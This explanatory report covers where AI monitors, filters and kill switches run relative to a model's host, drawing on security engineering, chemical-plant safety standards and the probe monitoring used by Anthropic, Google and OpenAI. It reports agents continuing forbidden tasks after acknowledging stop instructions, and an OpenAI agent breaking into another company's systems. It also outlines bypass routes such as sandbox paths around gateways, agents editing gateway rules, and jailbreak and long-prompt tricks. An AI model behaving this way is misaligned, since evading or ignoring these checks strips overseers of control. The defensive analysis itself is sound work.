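# Placement of AI safety monitors and kill switches outside the model's own host

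## What are AI monitors and kill switches, and what counts as outside the host?

People build monitors around an artificial intelligence (AI) model to watch what it does, and kill switches to halt it. Most of these models are large language models, programs that take in text and produce text. A model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, are stored in files. The computers that load those files and run the model, together with their system software, are the model's host. Monitors and kill switches can run on the host, next to it, or far away from it.

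The developer trains the model. The host operator runs the host, and may be the developer, a cloud company or a customer. The deployer uses the model in a product or workflow. A hospital that downloads a model's weights and runs them on its own servers is both host operator and deployer, while a start-up that buys access to a model over the internet is only a deployer.

### The path of one request

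Suppose a clerk at an insurance company asks an assistant to change a customer's address and email her a confirmation. The assistant is an agent, a model with tools that let it act over several steps.

The clerk's browser sends the sentence to the insurer's application server, where a program called the agent harness receives it. The harness adds standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools, then sends it all to the model. In OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents*, a guide for programmers, the harness also handles human approvals, tracing and the saved state of the run.

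The package next reaches a gateway, a shared server that requests to models pass through. Kubernetes is open-source software for running programs across many machines, and its *Gateway API Inference Extension* documents one arrangement for organisations that host their own models. The gateway first selects the pool of servers that run the requested model. It then forwards the request's details to a component called the endpoint picker, which compares measurements from those servers and selects the best one. The gateway routes the request to that server. A safety filter can also run at the gateway and examine the prompt before any model server receives it.

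The inference server is the program that holds the weights and computes the output, and the machine it runs on is the host in the strict sense. For the clerk's request, the output is a short text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The model cannot change an address by itself. The text goes back through the gateway, where a second filter may inspect it, to the harness.

The harness then calls the tool, and the insurer's database makes the change. Many harnesses call tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Under this standard, a tool server can be a local process or a remote service. The standard uses "host" differently from this report, to mean the application that contains the harness. For tools that execute code written by the model, the harness opens a sandbox, a confined environment with its own files and limited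 network access. The harness adds the tool's result to the package and calls the model again. If the agent takes one action at a time, the clerk's single sentence requires at least three calls to the model: one to request the address change, one to request the email, and one to write the reply.

| Step | Machine | Who controls it if the developer hosts the model | Who controls it if the insurer hosts the model |
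|---|---|---|---|
| Typing the request | Clerk's computer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Harness | Application server | Insurer, or the developer in a managed service | Insurer |
| Gateway and filters | Gateway servers | Developer; the insurer may add a gateway of its own | Insurer |
| Inference | Servers with AI chips | Developer or its cloud company | Insurer or its cloud company |
| Code execution | Sandbox | Insurer, developer or a specialist provider | Insurer or a specialist provider |
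| Address change | Database server | Insurer | Insurer |
| Email | Mail server | Email company | Email company |

Control of the harness passes most easily from one company to another. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a service in which customers define the task, the tools and the guardrails, and Anthropic runs the agent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the firms that supply tools and harnesses separately from developers and deployers. It also lists the third parties whose systems an agent reaches, such as merchants. Control within the insurer can also be split between two teams. In the scheme described in Kubernetes' *Introducing Gateway API Inference Extension* (2025), the owners of an AI workload decide which model the company serves, and the platform operators decide where and how it runs. A safety team may have permissions from one of these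 teams but not the other.

### Filter, monitor and kill switch

A filter inspects an input, an output or an action and can block it before it takes effect. A monitor observes behaviour and raises an alarm, and some monitors can also intervene. A kill switch halts a running model or agent, or cuts off its access, whether or not the model cooperates.

One product can do more than one of these jobs. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends routing agents through a gateway that looks for spikes in call rates, unusually large data pulls and repeated permission refusals. The gateway is a monitor if it only reports a spike, and it becomes a filter when it refuses the call. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies from five countries recommend that unusual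 patterns trigger "alerts or pauses", which combines a monitor with a kill switch.

People use "kill switch" more loosely in public debate. USA Today calls it a catch-all phrase for any guardrail that could prevent or disrupt unwanted action by an agent, which includes filters, restraints built into chips and research into how models work. The narrower meaning is more useful for questions of placement because its clause about cooperation excludes a popular substitute, telling the agent to stop.

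Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, tested how agents respond to such instructions. They wrote 900 high-risk tasks, each with a safety or control condition that the agent should obey, and gave them to OpenClaw, an agent program, running on the model GPT-5.2. The agent continued on the forbidden course in 63% of the tasks. Safety add-ons from the public OpenClaw collection lowered the figure to 58%, and an automated system for choosing add-ons lowered it to 59%. Agents often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another route. The percentages cover more than failures to stop, because the researchers also counted cases in which the agent only gave usable help toward the forbidden goal. None of the three set-ups included a control that cuts off the agent's process, network or credentials. The experiment does support the distinction between a kill switch and a stop message, which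 the model reads and may disregard.

### Inline, out-of-band and the control plane

An inline component sits on the path that every request must take, so no request passes without its decision. The endpoint picker is an ordinary example. Istio's *Kubernetes Gateway API Inference Extension* explains that the gateway sends incoming requests to the picker, which decides where they should go. The picker is designed for efficiency, but a safety filter can use the same kind of hook. Every inline check adds some delay, and the system's designers must decide what happens when the check does not respond.

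Out-of-band components use a channel or hardware separate from the one that carries the model's ordinary work. An example is a small management processor with its own network port, which can cut a server's power while the main processor hangs. A monitor that reads copies of the traffic is off the path, but it is out-of-band only if the copies reach it by a separate route. If the host itself writes the copies and sends them over its usual network connection, a fault in the host can stop them from reaching the monitor.

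The control plane consists of the systems that start, stop and configure workloads. It matters for shutdown because software such as Kubernetes normally keeps a set number of copies running and replaces any that die. An operator who kills an inference process without changing that setting may find a new copy running a minute later. OpenAI uses the term differently, calling the harness "the control plane around the model". The harness and the systems that manage the model's servers can belong to different organisations. The insurer's harness can end the clerk's run but has no authority over the developer's servers. The developer can switch off the model but may be unable to reach the insurer's harness.

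If the filter at the gateway crashes, a system that fails open lets requests pass unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks all requests until the filter recovers, so the clerk cannot work. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want agents to stop and escalate to human reviewers in uncertain situations, which is close to failing closed. They also want agents to keep working in part when some functions fail. A designer can satisfy both only by deciding in advance which functions may continue without their checks. Looking up an address is a better candidate than changing one.

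Monitors and kill switches can fail too. A monitor that only watches traffic fails open, meaning the traffic continues after the monitor crashes, unless another component raises an alarm when the monitor stops reporting. A kill switch that works by sending a command also fails open if the link breaks. By contrast, Sherlock suggested to IT Brew using credentials that expire after a set time, so that the agent loses its access unless somebody renews it.

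### Degrees of outside

Separation helps because a fault or an intruder on one side does not automatically reach the other. How much it helps depends on what can go wrong, and there are several kinds of compromise:

- Hostile text in an email or web page can steer a model away from its instructions, an attack known as prompt injection.
- Poisoned training data, or tampering with the stored files, can alter the weights.
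- A model may come out of training with goals that its operator did not intend, and may conceal them.
- A corrupted tool can return false results or smuggle instructions to the model.
- A thief who steals an agent's keys can act under its identity.
- An intruder with administrator rights on the host can read or change whatever runs there, including safety components.

The weakest form of outside placement is a separate process on the same machine. A filter that runs as its own program keeps running if the inference server crashes, but the two still share the operating system, memory, disk and power supply. A system crash therefore stops both programs, and an administrator's password gives access to both.

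Putting the monitor or kill switch in another virtual machine separates it further from the model. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, and several can run on one physical server. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends them for isolating workloads, since code that an agent generates can reach the files, credentials and network of its environment. Virtual machines on the same server still share the hypervisor, the software that divides up the server. A flaw in the hypervisor can let a program in one virtual machine break into another, and whoever administers it can pause or delete both. A failure of the physical server can also stop both.

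A monitor may instead run on another processor in the same server, such as the management processor described above or a network card with its own processor. It keeps its own memory and software even if an intruder takes over the main operating system. It still depends on the server's power supply and the manufacturer's built-in software, and the host operator's staff usually hold its passwords. Commercial interest in hardware protection is recent. IT Brew mentions Nvidia's Sentry, launched on 28 September 2026, which is meant to monitor and quarantine agents that leave their boundaries.

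A separate machine on another network is unaffected by the server's faults, but the two networks often share a login system. If the same administrator accounts work on both networks, an intruder who steals one can enter either. The monitor also still relies on data from the host, and an intruder who controls the host can falsify that data.

A separate organisation has its own staff, accounts and management, so a single dishonest or careless administrator cannot disable both organisations' systems. However, the two may rent from the same cloud company or install the same faulty software update. The outside organisation also relies on the host operator to keep sending data and to carry out its commands, so the operator can disable the control without an attack, simply by no longer cooperating.

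These degrees describe the distance between a safety component and the host. Much current engineering separates other things, such as the harness and the sandbox where code executes. Anthropic keeps these two apart and connects them through an append-only log, while OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* allows them to share a machine or run separately. A control outside the sandbox may therefore still run on the same server as everything else. In interim advice of August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends a fuller separation where possible, between agent execution, supporting infrastructure and inference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

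According to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the same advice grades isolation on two four-level scales. The computing scale ranges from running an agent alongside other workloads with no isolation to running it on dedicated hardware. The network scale ranges from unrestricted access to no external access and a locally hosted model. Both measure how well an organisation has contained the agent, but containment can hinder outside monitoring. At the highest level of network isolation, no live data can leave, so an outside organisation could not watch the model as it runs.

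### What a shutdown stops

A person who reaches for a kill switch may want to stop one agent run, one model service or every copy of a model.

The smallest thing a kill switch can target is a single run. The harness is the natural place to stop it, because the harness controls whether the model is called again. Destroying the sandbox may not stop the run for good. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026) reports that OpenAI's toolkit keeps the state of a run outside the sandbox and restores it in a new container after the old one disappears. This is a sensible guard against accidental loss, but it means that an operator has to end the run itself. Some agents also start sub-agents, which need stopping too.

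A model service is a model that a host operator offers to many users at once. The operator can shut down its inference servers or block its name at the gateway. Blocking the name is quicker but may leave the model reachable, because the public name is only a label that Kubernetes maps to an underlying model, and a second label may map to the same model. Either method interrupts every customer of the service. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping a building or data centre could be "trivially easy", by cutting power or blocking internet access, but that doing so halts all the other work there and exposes the company to liability.

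Stopping every copy of a model is a different task for a kill switch, because weights are files that people can copy. A developer that has kept the weights on its own servers can find all the copies, but after a public release nobody has a complete list. Jason Rebholz, who runs the security company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is nearly impossible today and compared it to shutting down the internet globally.

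Stopping a model can also leave the agent running. The harness holds the goal, the history and the keys to the tools, and it can send the same package to another model. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that if his connection to OpenAI fails, he can switch to Anthropic, then to a cloud company's model, then to a Chinese one. He adds that a harness may be 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere, and concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. His conclusion holds for a harness that nobody can locate, but the insurer knows where its harness runs and can stop it like any other program. A harness also needs an account with a second commercial provider before it can switch to it. According to Turner's report, the NCSC advises that "pulling the plug" may require more than stopping the AI process, and that operators should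 also be able to restrict network access quickly and cut communication between agents and the model infrastructure.

None of this recalls an action that has already been sent. The Model Context Protocol lets an application cancel a tool call in progress, but the cancellation may arrive after the tool has finished, and the tool server may ignore it if the request cannot be cancelled. In the protocol's Ruby software kit, cancellation is cooperative, meaning that a long-running tool has to check from time to time whether it has been asked to stop, and the kit does not force it to. If the insurer halts every component a second after the harness sends its calls, the database may already hold the new address and the email company may already have delivered the confirmation. Staff would then have to restore the old address and write to the customer again.

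## Why separate a safety function from the system it guards?

A shutdown cannot recall an email that has already been sent, so the most useful check happens before the harness sends its call. The agent must not be able to skip that check, alter it or argue its way past it. Computer security engineers worked on almost the same problem in the early 1970s, when the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer.

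### The reference monitor

The Air Force worried about what *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) called a malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to take control of the operating system from inside. Locked doors and protected phone lines do not stop such a person. They do not stop an agent either, because the insurer has deliberately let it in and given it tools.

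Anderson's panel recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what that program may do. The list can be a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions in the cells. In the insurer's grid, the agent's row might hold "read" under customer records, "update" under addresses and nothing under payments.

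Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- **Always invoked.** If some programs escape the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements themselves.
- **Tamper-proof.** If a program can change the mechanism, its verdicts are worthless.
- **Small enough to verify.** People must be able to analyse and test it completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

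The usual substitute for verification is to hire experts to try to break into the system. Anderson thought this proved little, because if the experts fail, the owner still does not know whether the system is secure.

Security engineers call all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a system's security to hold its trusted computing base. Designers try to keep this base small because a flaw in it can undo all of the system's security, while flaws elsewhere do limited harm. They can judge the placement of a safety component by what its trusted computing base would include. For a filter on the model's own host, that is the whole host.

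Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs read and wrote files by calling the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the operating system itself counted as the reference monitor, its 200,000 or 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it several times.

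### Testing a prompt and a gateway

Suppose the insurer writes a safety rule into the standing instructions: "Stop if the clerk has not confirmed the new address." The harness can include this rule in every call, but no component checks the model's output against it. The model computes its output from the whole package, including the rule, and may continue despite the rule, as the agent that Li and colleagues tested often did.

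A stop instruction in a prompt is not tamper-proof either, because prompt injection can override it and a harness that shortens long conversations may drop it. It also fails the size requirement, because the model itself has to apply the rule. The model has billions of weights, which makes it far larger than GCOS III, and nobody can test its response to every possible text.

A separate gateway can do much better, but only if the agent cannot bypass it. Every connection to the insurer's database must go through the gateway if the database refuses all others. But if the sandbox also has a route to the database and the harness leaves a password in the sandbox, code written by the agent can go around the gateway.

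Running the gateway on its own machine, with its own administrator accounts, keeps the agent from rewriting the rules. But staff can still change them, and so can anyone who takes over a staff account.

The size of the trusted computing base depends on what the gateway does. A rule that allows one address change per open case takes a few lines of code, and an engineer can test it thoroughly. Many gateways also choose servers, keep logs and run plug-ins, and all of that code joins the trusted computing base if a flaw in it could let a request through. A filter that uses a language model to look for harmful intent is as hard to verify as the model it guards. The insurer can limit the damage by letting the rule check grant permission and allowing the language model only to refuse. A mistake by the language model can then block a good request or miss a bad one, but it cannot grant anything the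 rules forbid.

Anderson's concept also assumes that the system has identified its users correctly, that the hardware works, and that the building and communication lines are secure. It covers only permission, so an agent that is allowed to update addresses can enter the wrong one, and the reference monitor will let it. Catching that error requires a judgement about meaning, and nobody has yet built a monitor that can make such judgements and is still small enough to verify. Permission checks and kill switches can therefore realistically meet the three requirements, but most monitors of behaviour cannot.

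### Chemical plants and Simplex

Chemical plants divide the work in a similar way. A control system keeps temperatures and pressures where the operators want them, and a safety system shuts the process down when they become dangerous. The International Electrotechnical Commission sets rules for these safety systems in *Functional safety* (2017), a standard better known as IEC 61511.

Ed Marszal, who runs the safety consultancy Kenexis and has long sat on a committee that works on the standard, explains its clauses in a podcast. The safety system must be "separate and independent" from the control system, but only to the extent that sharing would compromise its integrity, a qualification Marszal calls backpedalling. The two systems may exchange operating information and even share equipment, but anything shared that could disable a safety function must meet the requirements of the most demanding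 safety function it affects. On a fired heater, for example, several alarms close the same fuel valve, so the valve must meet the strictest of their requirements. By the same rule, if an agent's harness and its kill switch depend on one login system, the insurer would have to build and test that login system as safety equipment.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), guidance for plant owners, lists reasons to separate safety systems from control systems. Separation reduces the faults that can disable both at once, and it makes the safety system easier to validate and to defend against intruders. It also leaves engineers free to change the control system, which they do far more often than they change the safety system. AI products have the same imbalance, since a company may revise its prompts every week and has no reason to revise its kill switch as often. Separation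 also leaves less to analyse, an argument Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum make in the title of their book chapter, *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

The guidance also describes how plants have moved away from full separation. Older plants often had separate controllers, networks and engineering workstations, frequently from different suppliers. Newer ones increasingly put both systems on one network, sometimes with a shared workstation, and a few run both functions in the same controller. Certified products exist for all of these arrangements. However, the association warns that in integrated plants the same team may design, modify and maintain both systems, so one person's mistake can affect both even when they run on separate controllers.

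IEC 61511 also limits how much a plant may rely on its ordinary control system for protection. According to another Kenexis episode, engineers may assume that this system lowers a risk by at most a factor of 10. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on how much a safety case may rely on the model's own refusals, however well the model scores on tests.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, took a different approach in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes his Simplex architecture as combining a high-performance controller with a high-assurance one while keeping the safety of the high-assurance controller. The University of Illinois lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity* show the architecture as a complex subsystem that normally does the work, a simple and reliable fallback,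 and a check that switches between them.

Sha used sorting as an example. A fast but unverified new program sorts a list, and a small trusted program checks the result. If the check fails, a slow but verified method sorts the list again. The final result is correct even if the new program is badly wrong, so nobody has to prove anything about it.

The insurer could copy this arrangement by letting the agent handle address changes and returning the clerk to an ordinary web form whenever a check fails. This would work because the form is a safe fallback and the check is easier than the task. For many agent tasks, the check is not easier. Checking that a thousand lines of code contain no hidden flaw, for example, may be harder than writing them. The switch must also happen while the fallback can still help, which in this case means before the confirmation email is sent.

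### How much a second layer adds

If two safety layers each miss 5% of dangerous events, and their misses are independent, 0.25% of those events (0.05 × 0.05) will get past both. That is 25 out of every 10,000, on average.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the two layers may share a server, a software library or a blind spot. Reliability engineers often use a simple correction for this. They call the share of each layer's failures that has a common cause β (beta), and assume that these failures strike both layers together while the rest remain independent. If each layer misses a fraction p of events, both miss roughly

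βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p at 5% and β at 10%, the first term is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%, and the second is (0.9 × 0.05)², or about 0.2%. The total is about 0.7%, so about 70 events in 10,000 get through instead of 25. The table extends the example to other values of β and to a third layer with the same weakness.

| Share of failures in common (β) | Missed by two layers | Missed by three layers |
|---|---|---|
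| 0% | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.51% |
| 25% | 1.39% | 1.26% |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2.50% |
| 100% | 5.00% | 5.00% |

When the shared part is 10%, a third layer helps little, because all the layers miss the same 0.5% no matter how many similar ones are added. Halving the shared part to 5% lowers the miss rate for two layers to 0.48%, slightly better than adding the third. These figures are illustrative, and the formula describes events that occur by chance. An attacker who looks for inputs that defeat both layers will succeed more often than any average suggests.

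### Programs and models that fail together

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the majority's answer is used. Engineers once hoped that such versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Knight and Leveson gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the project with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted versions on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a separate, heavily tested program.

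Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others succeeded in more than 99% of cases. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. Programmers working separately, even at different universities, made the same mistakes on the hard parts of the problem. For instance, four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds the numbers.

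Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had tested a single application and concluded only that the method may deliver less reliability than the independence formula predicts, not that multiple versions are useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, added that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. The question is current again because language models have made extra versions cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out.

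Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard and 349 on one run by the company Hugging Face. When two models both got a Stanford question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

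Models from the same company or built on the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often. Each factor added about 7 or 8 percentage points to the rate of agreement in the Hugging Face data. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

Two studies found similar patterns elsewhere. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, against the 0.1 to 0.3 it cites for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, although for 98% of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

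None of this gives a value of β for AI monitors, because the models answered exam, legal and forecasting questions and didn't have to spot dangerous actions. The figures from Kim and colleagues also measure how often models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

Another test by Kim and colleagues, in which one model graded others, comes closest to monitoring. The grader overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and this effect was strongest for models from its own company or family. It also underrated models better than itself because it rejected correct answers to questions it had got wrong.

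A monitor from the same family as the model it watches is therefore likely to miss more than its own error rate suggests, especially where the model is also wrong. If the model misreads a forged letter as a genuine customer request, the monitor may well misread it the same way. If the insurer chose a cheaper, weaker member of the family, it should also expect false alarms about actions the monitor cannot interpret.

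Buying the monitor from another company should help somewhat, but a good deal of the overlap also exists between companies. A different kind of check helps more. For example, the contents of the forged letter cannot influence a rule that stops the agent after 20 address changes in an hour, because the rule only counts changes.

### Triton

In 2017 attackers reached a safety system that was separate from plant control. According to Nozomi Networks' *TRITON*, malware caused the safety system at a Middle Eastern petrochemical plant to shut the process down. The malware targeted Triconex controllers, which bring a plant to a safe stop. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) analysed it in *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019).

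The attackers first needed control of a computer inside the safety network. From there, the malware communicated with the controller over the same protocol as the engineers' programming software. The protocol required no password or encryption, although owners could restrict which machines connected. Once installed, the malware let the attackers read and change the controller's memory and run their own code. A physical key switch on the controller determines when engineers may reprogram it, but an infected controller carried out the attackers' commands whatever the position of the key.

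OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes, records that the attack failed and the plant shut down safely. CISA explains that engineers design such controllers to fail in a predictable way. The safe shutdown supports failing closed, but the plant's owners could not have relied on it against attackers who could rewrite the controller's program.

The attackers came in through the engineers' maintenance route. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised owners to remove and lock away the key, to show operators an alarm whenever a controller is in programming mode, and to keep laptops from other networks off the safety network unless staff have cleaned them.

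An AI gateway has a maintenance route too, through the accounts and files that staff use to update its rules. If a company lets a coding agent edit the gateway's configuration files, the agent can change those rules just as someone at a safety engineer's workstation could change a safety system's settings. Putting the gateway on another machine will not prevent this. Routes like this one largely determine whether outside layers still work after the model or its host has been compromised.

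### The costs of distance

Separation also has drawbacks. The argument for keeping safety functions close to the model is that they have more context and can act faster. A monitor at another company may detect that an agent changed an address without having access to the conversation in which the clerk asked for the change. It then has to let doubtful actions pass or raise alarms about innocent ones. Too many false alarms tempt staff to create exceptions, and the check then no longer runs on every action.

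Delay grows with the number of steps. If a remote check takes a fifth of a second, the clerk's three model calls and two tool calls take one second longer, which she may not notice. An agent that makes 500 calls takes 100 seconds longer. Anderson saw the problem in 1972 and expected general-purpose computers to need special hardware to check every reference fast enough. A monitor that reads copies of the traffic adds no delay, but the email may have been sent by the time it raises an alarm.

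Knight and Leveson noted that redundancy can also lower a system's overall reliability, because it adds components that can fail. A remote check that fails closed stops the clerk's work whenever the network link goes down, and an outage at a service that many companies share would stop work at all of them.

Chemical plants recover some of the lost context by letting the control system send operating data to the safety system while keeping the shutdown decision separate. The insurer can likewise send an outside monitor the whole conversation along with each proposed action, but this would give another organisation a copy of its customers' correspondence.

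## Where should filters and monitors run, and what can each position see?

The insurer can keep more of its customers' correspondence to itself by checking requests at points they already pass through. There are six such points. Two are on the model's host, one inside the inference process and one beside it in a separate program. The third is the gateway. The fourth is a tool broker, which receives the agent's tool calls, decides which to allow, and carries them out with passwords that the agent never holds. The fifth is a firewall or proxy at the network boundary, which controls which machines may connect to each other. The sixth is separate hardware, such as a network card with its own processor.

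| Position | What it sees | What it can block | Delay and cost | What it shares with the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the inference process | The model's internal numbers, the prompt and the output as it appears | The rest of an answer, including an unfinished tool call | Almost none for a small classifier, but each model needs its own | Everything |
| Beside the model on the same host | Prompt and output | An answer, if the inference server waits for the verdict | The running time of the check, plus some of the host's computing power | Operating system, power supply, administrators |
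| Gateway | Prompts and outputs of many users and models | Whole requests and answers | A network trip, plus the running time of any classifier | Often the login system and cloud account |
| Tool broker | Tool, arguments, agent's identity, result | A single action | Very little for a rule; minutes or hours if a person must approve | Often nothing, though it may share a machine with the harness |
| Network boundary | Destination, time and volume; content only if it decrypts traffic | Connections | Little for simple rules, more for decryption | Network equipment, often administrators |
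| Separate hardware | Traffic that crosses the card, and parts of the server's memory | Connections, or everything the agent runs | Special equipment; little delay for simple rules | The power supply and casing of the server it sits in |

The positions at the top of the table provide the most information about the model's computation but are the least independent of the host. The tool broker has exact information about the action and depends little on the host, but it may have no record of the agent's reasons for the action.

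### Why activation probes run on the host

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads them. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

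p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations for the current token, w and b are numbers learned when the probe was trained, and σ converts any total to a number between 0 and 1.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calculates the computation needed to monitor a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. The probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate language model with 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion. The probe needs far fewer because the monitored model has already computed the probe's inputs.

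Those inputs are large and slow to move. At two bytes each, the activations in this example take up about 377 kilobytes per token, compared with a few bytes for the token's text. A prompt of 100,000 tokens would produce nearly 38 gigabytes. When Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes, moving activations out of the AI chips' memory took so much longer than computing them that the team recomputed them each time. A live service that sent its activations to a distant monitor would have to move similar volumes continuously.

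The probe outputs a single number. The host can send it to the gateway, which can withhold the answer, or to the tool broker, which can hold back an action. An outside organisation could also recompute the activations from the text, but it would need its own copy of the weights and enough chips to run the model.

### Anthropic's and Google's probes

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that stop its model, Claude, from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules from which Anthropic generates training examples. The first generation checked prompts and outputs separately. Attackers got around it by splitting a harmful question across the functions of a computer program, or by having Claude refer to chemicals as food flavourings, so that neither the prompt nor the output looked harmful by itself.

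Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the output together with the prompt. They offered outside testers rewards for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The rate of serious jailbreaks fell from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, but the new classifier needed 50% more computing power. A filter that receives only outputs is therefore at a disadvantage, even if its classifier is good.

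The final design reduces computation by using two stages. A probe reads Claude's activations throughout each exchange and smooths its score over several tokens, so that one odd word does not trigger it. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

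The team evaluated this design on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Some of the flagged queries may have been real attacks, so the false refusal rate was at most 0.05%. The original classifiers had refused 0.38%. A two-stage version without a probe refused 0.036%, so compared with that version, the probe saved compute but did not reduce refusals.

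Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that its classifiers add roughly 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. The percentage would be higher for a model that uses less compute, because the second classifier would still use the same amount.

In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious jailbreak, defined as an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack drew detailed answers to all eight. The version without a probe had allowed five serious jailbreaks in 569,000 attempts, so the difference in rates could be due to chance.

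Two checks seem to share fewer mistakes when they read different kinds of data, even if both come from the same company. The probe's scores correlated less with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other, although all of them had learned from similar examples. Adding a probe to a classifier also stopped more attacks than adding a second classifier.

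The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the language-model classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could create jailbreaks, however good the classifiers were. They tested protection against people who misuse Claude for weapons, so their results do not show whether a probe would catch an agent that damages its own operator's systems.

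*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper covers only what users send to the model, not what it writes.

Long prompts were the main difficulty. If a user hides one malicious request among whole libraries of code, a probe that averages its score over the prompt dilutes the signal, and it missed 99% of these attacks. The team selected a design that computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3%. The team trained it only on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

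Google's design also has two stages. A very high or very low probe score determines the result by itself, and a language model reads the uncertain cases. One such combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

On its own, the selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about security. These figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05% on live traffic because they come from test sets. The probe also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of them. Google has put probes into production based on this work, but Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

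### OpenAI's staged monitoring

OpenAI has used activations to watch for misconduct by its own models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring that the company expanded after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which work in stages, each more sophisticated and using more computing power than the last.

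The investigators examine the agent's tool actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards. The sequence matters because an agent can steal data through steps that each look ordinary.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Even if everyone meets these targets, the agent could continue for about an hour after the system first detects the activity. The teams may still be able to interrupt a break-in that takes days, but they would be too late to prevent a deletion that takes a second.

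OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. For Astra, a more capable model, the requirement has covered all use involving tools since August 2026. OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and left out some training and other runs that involved tools.

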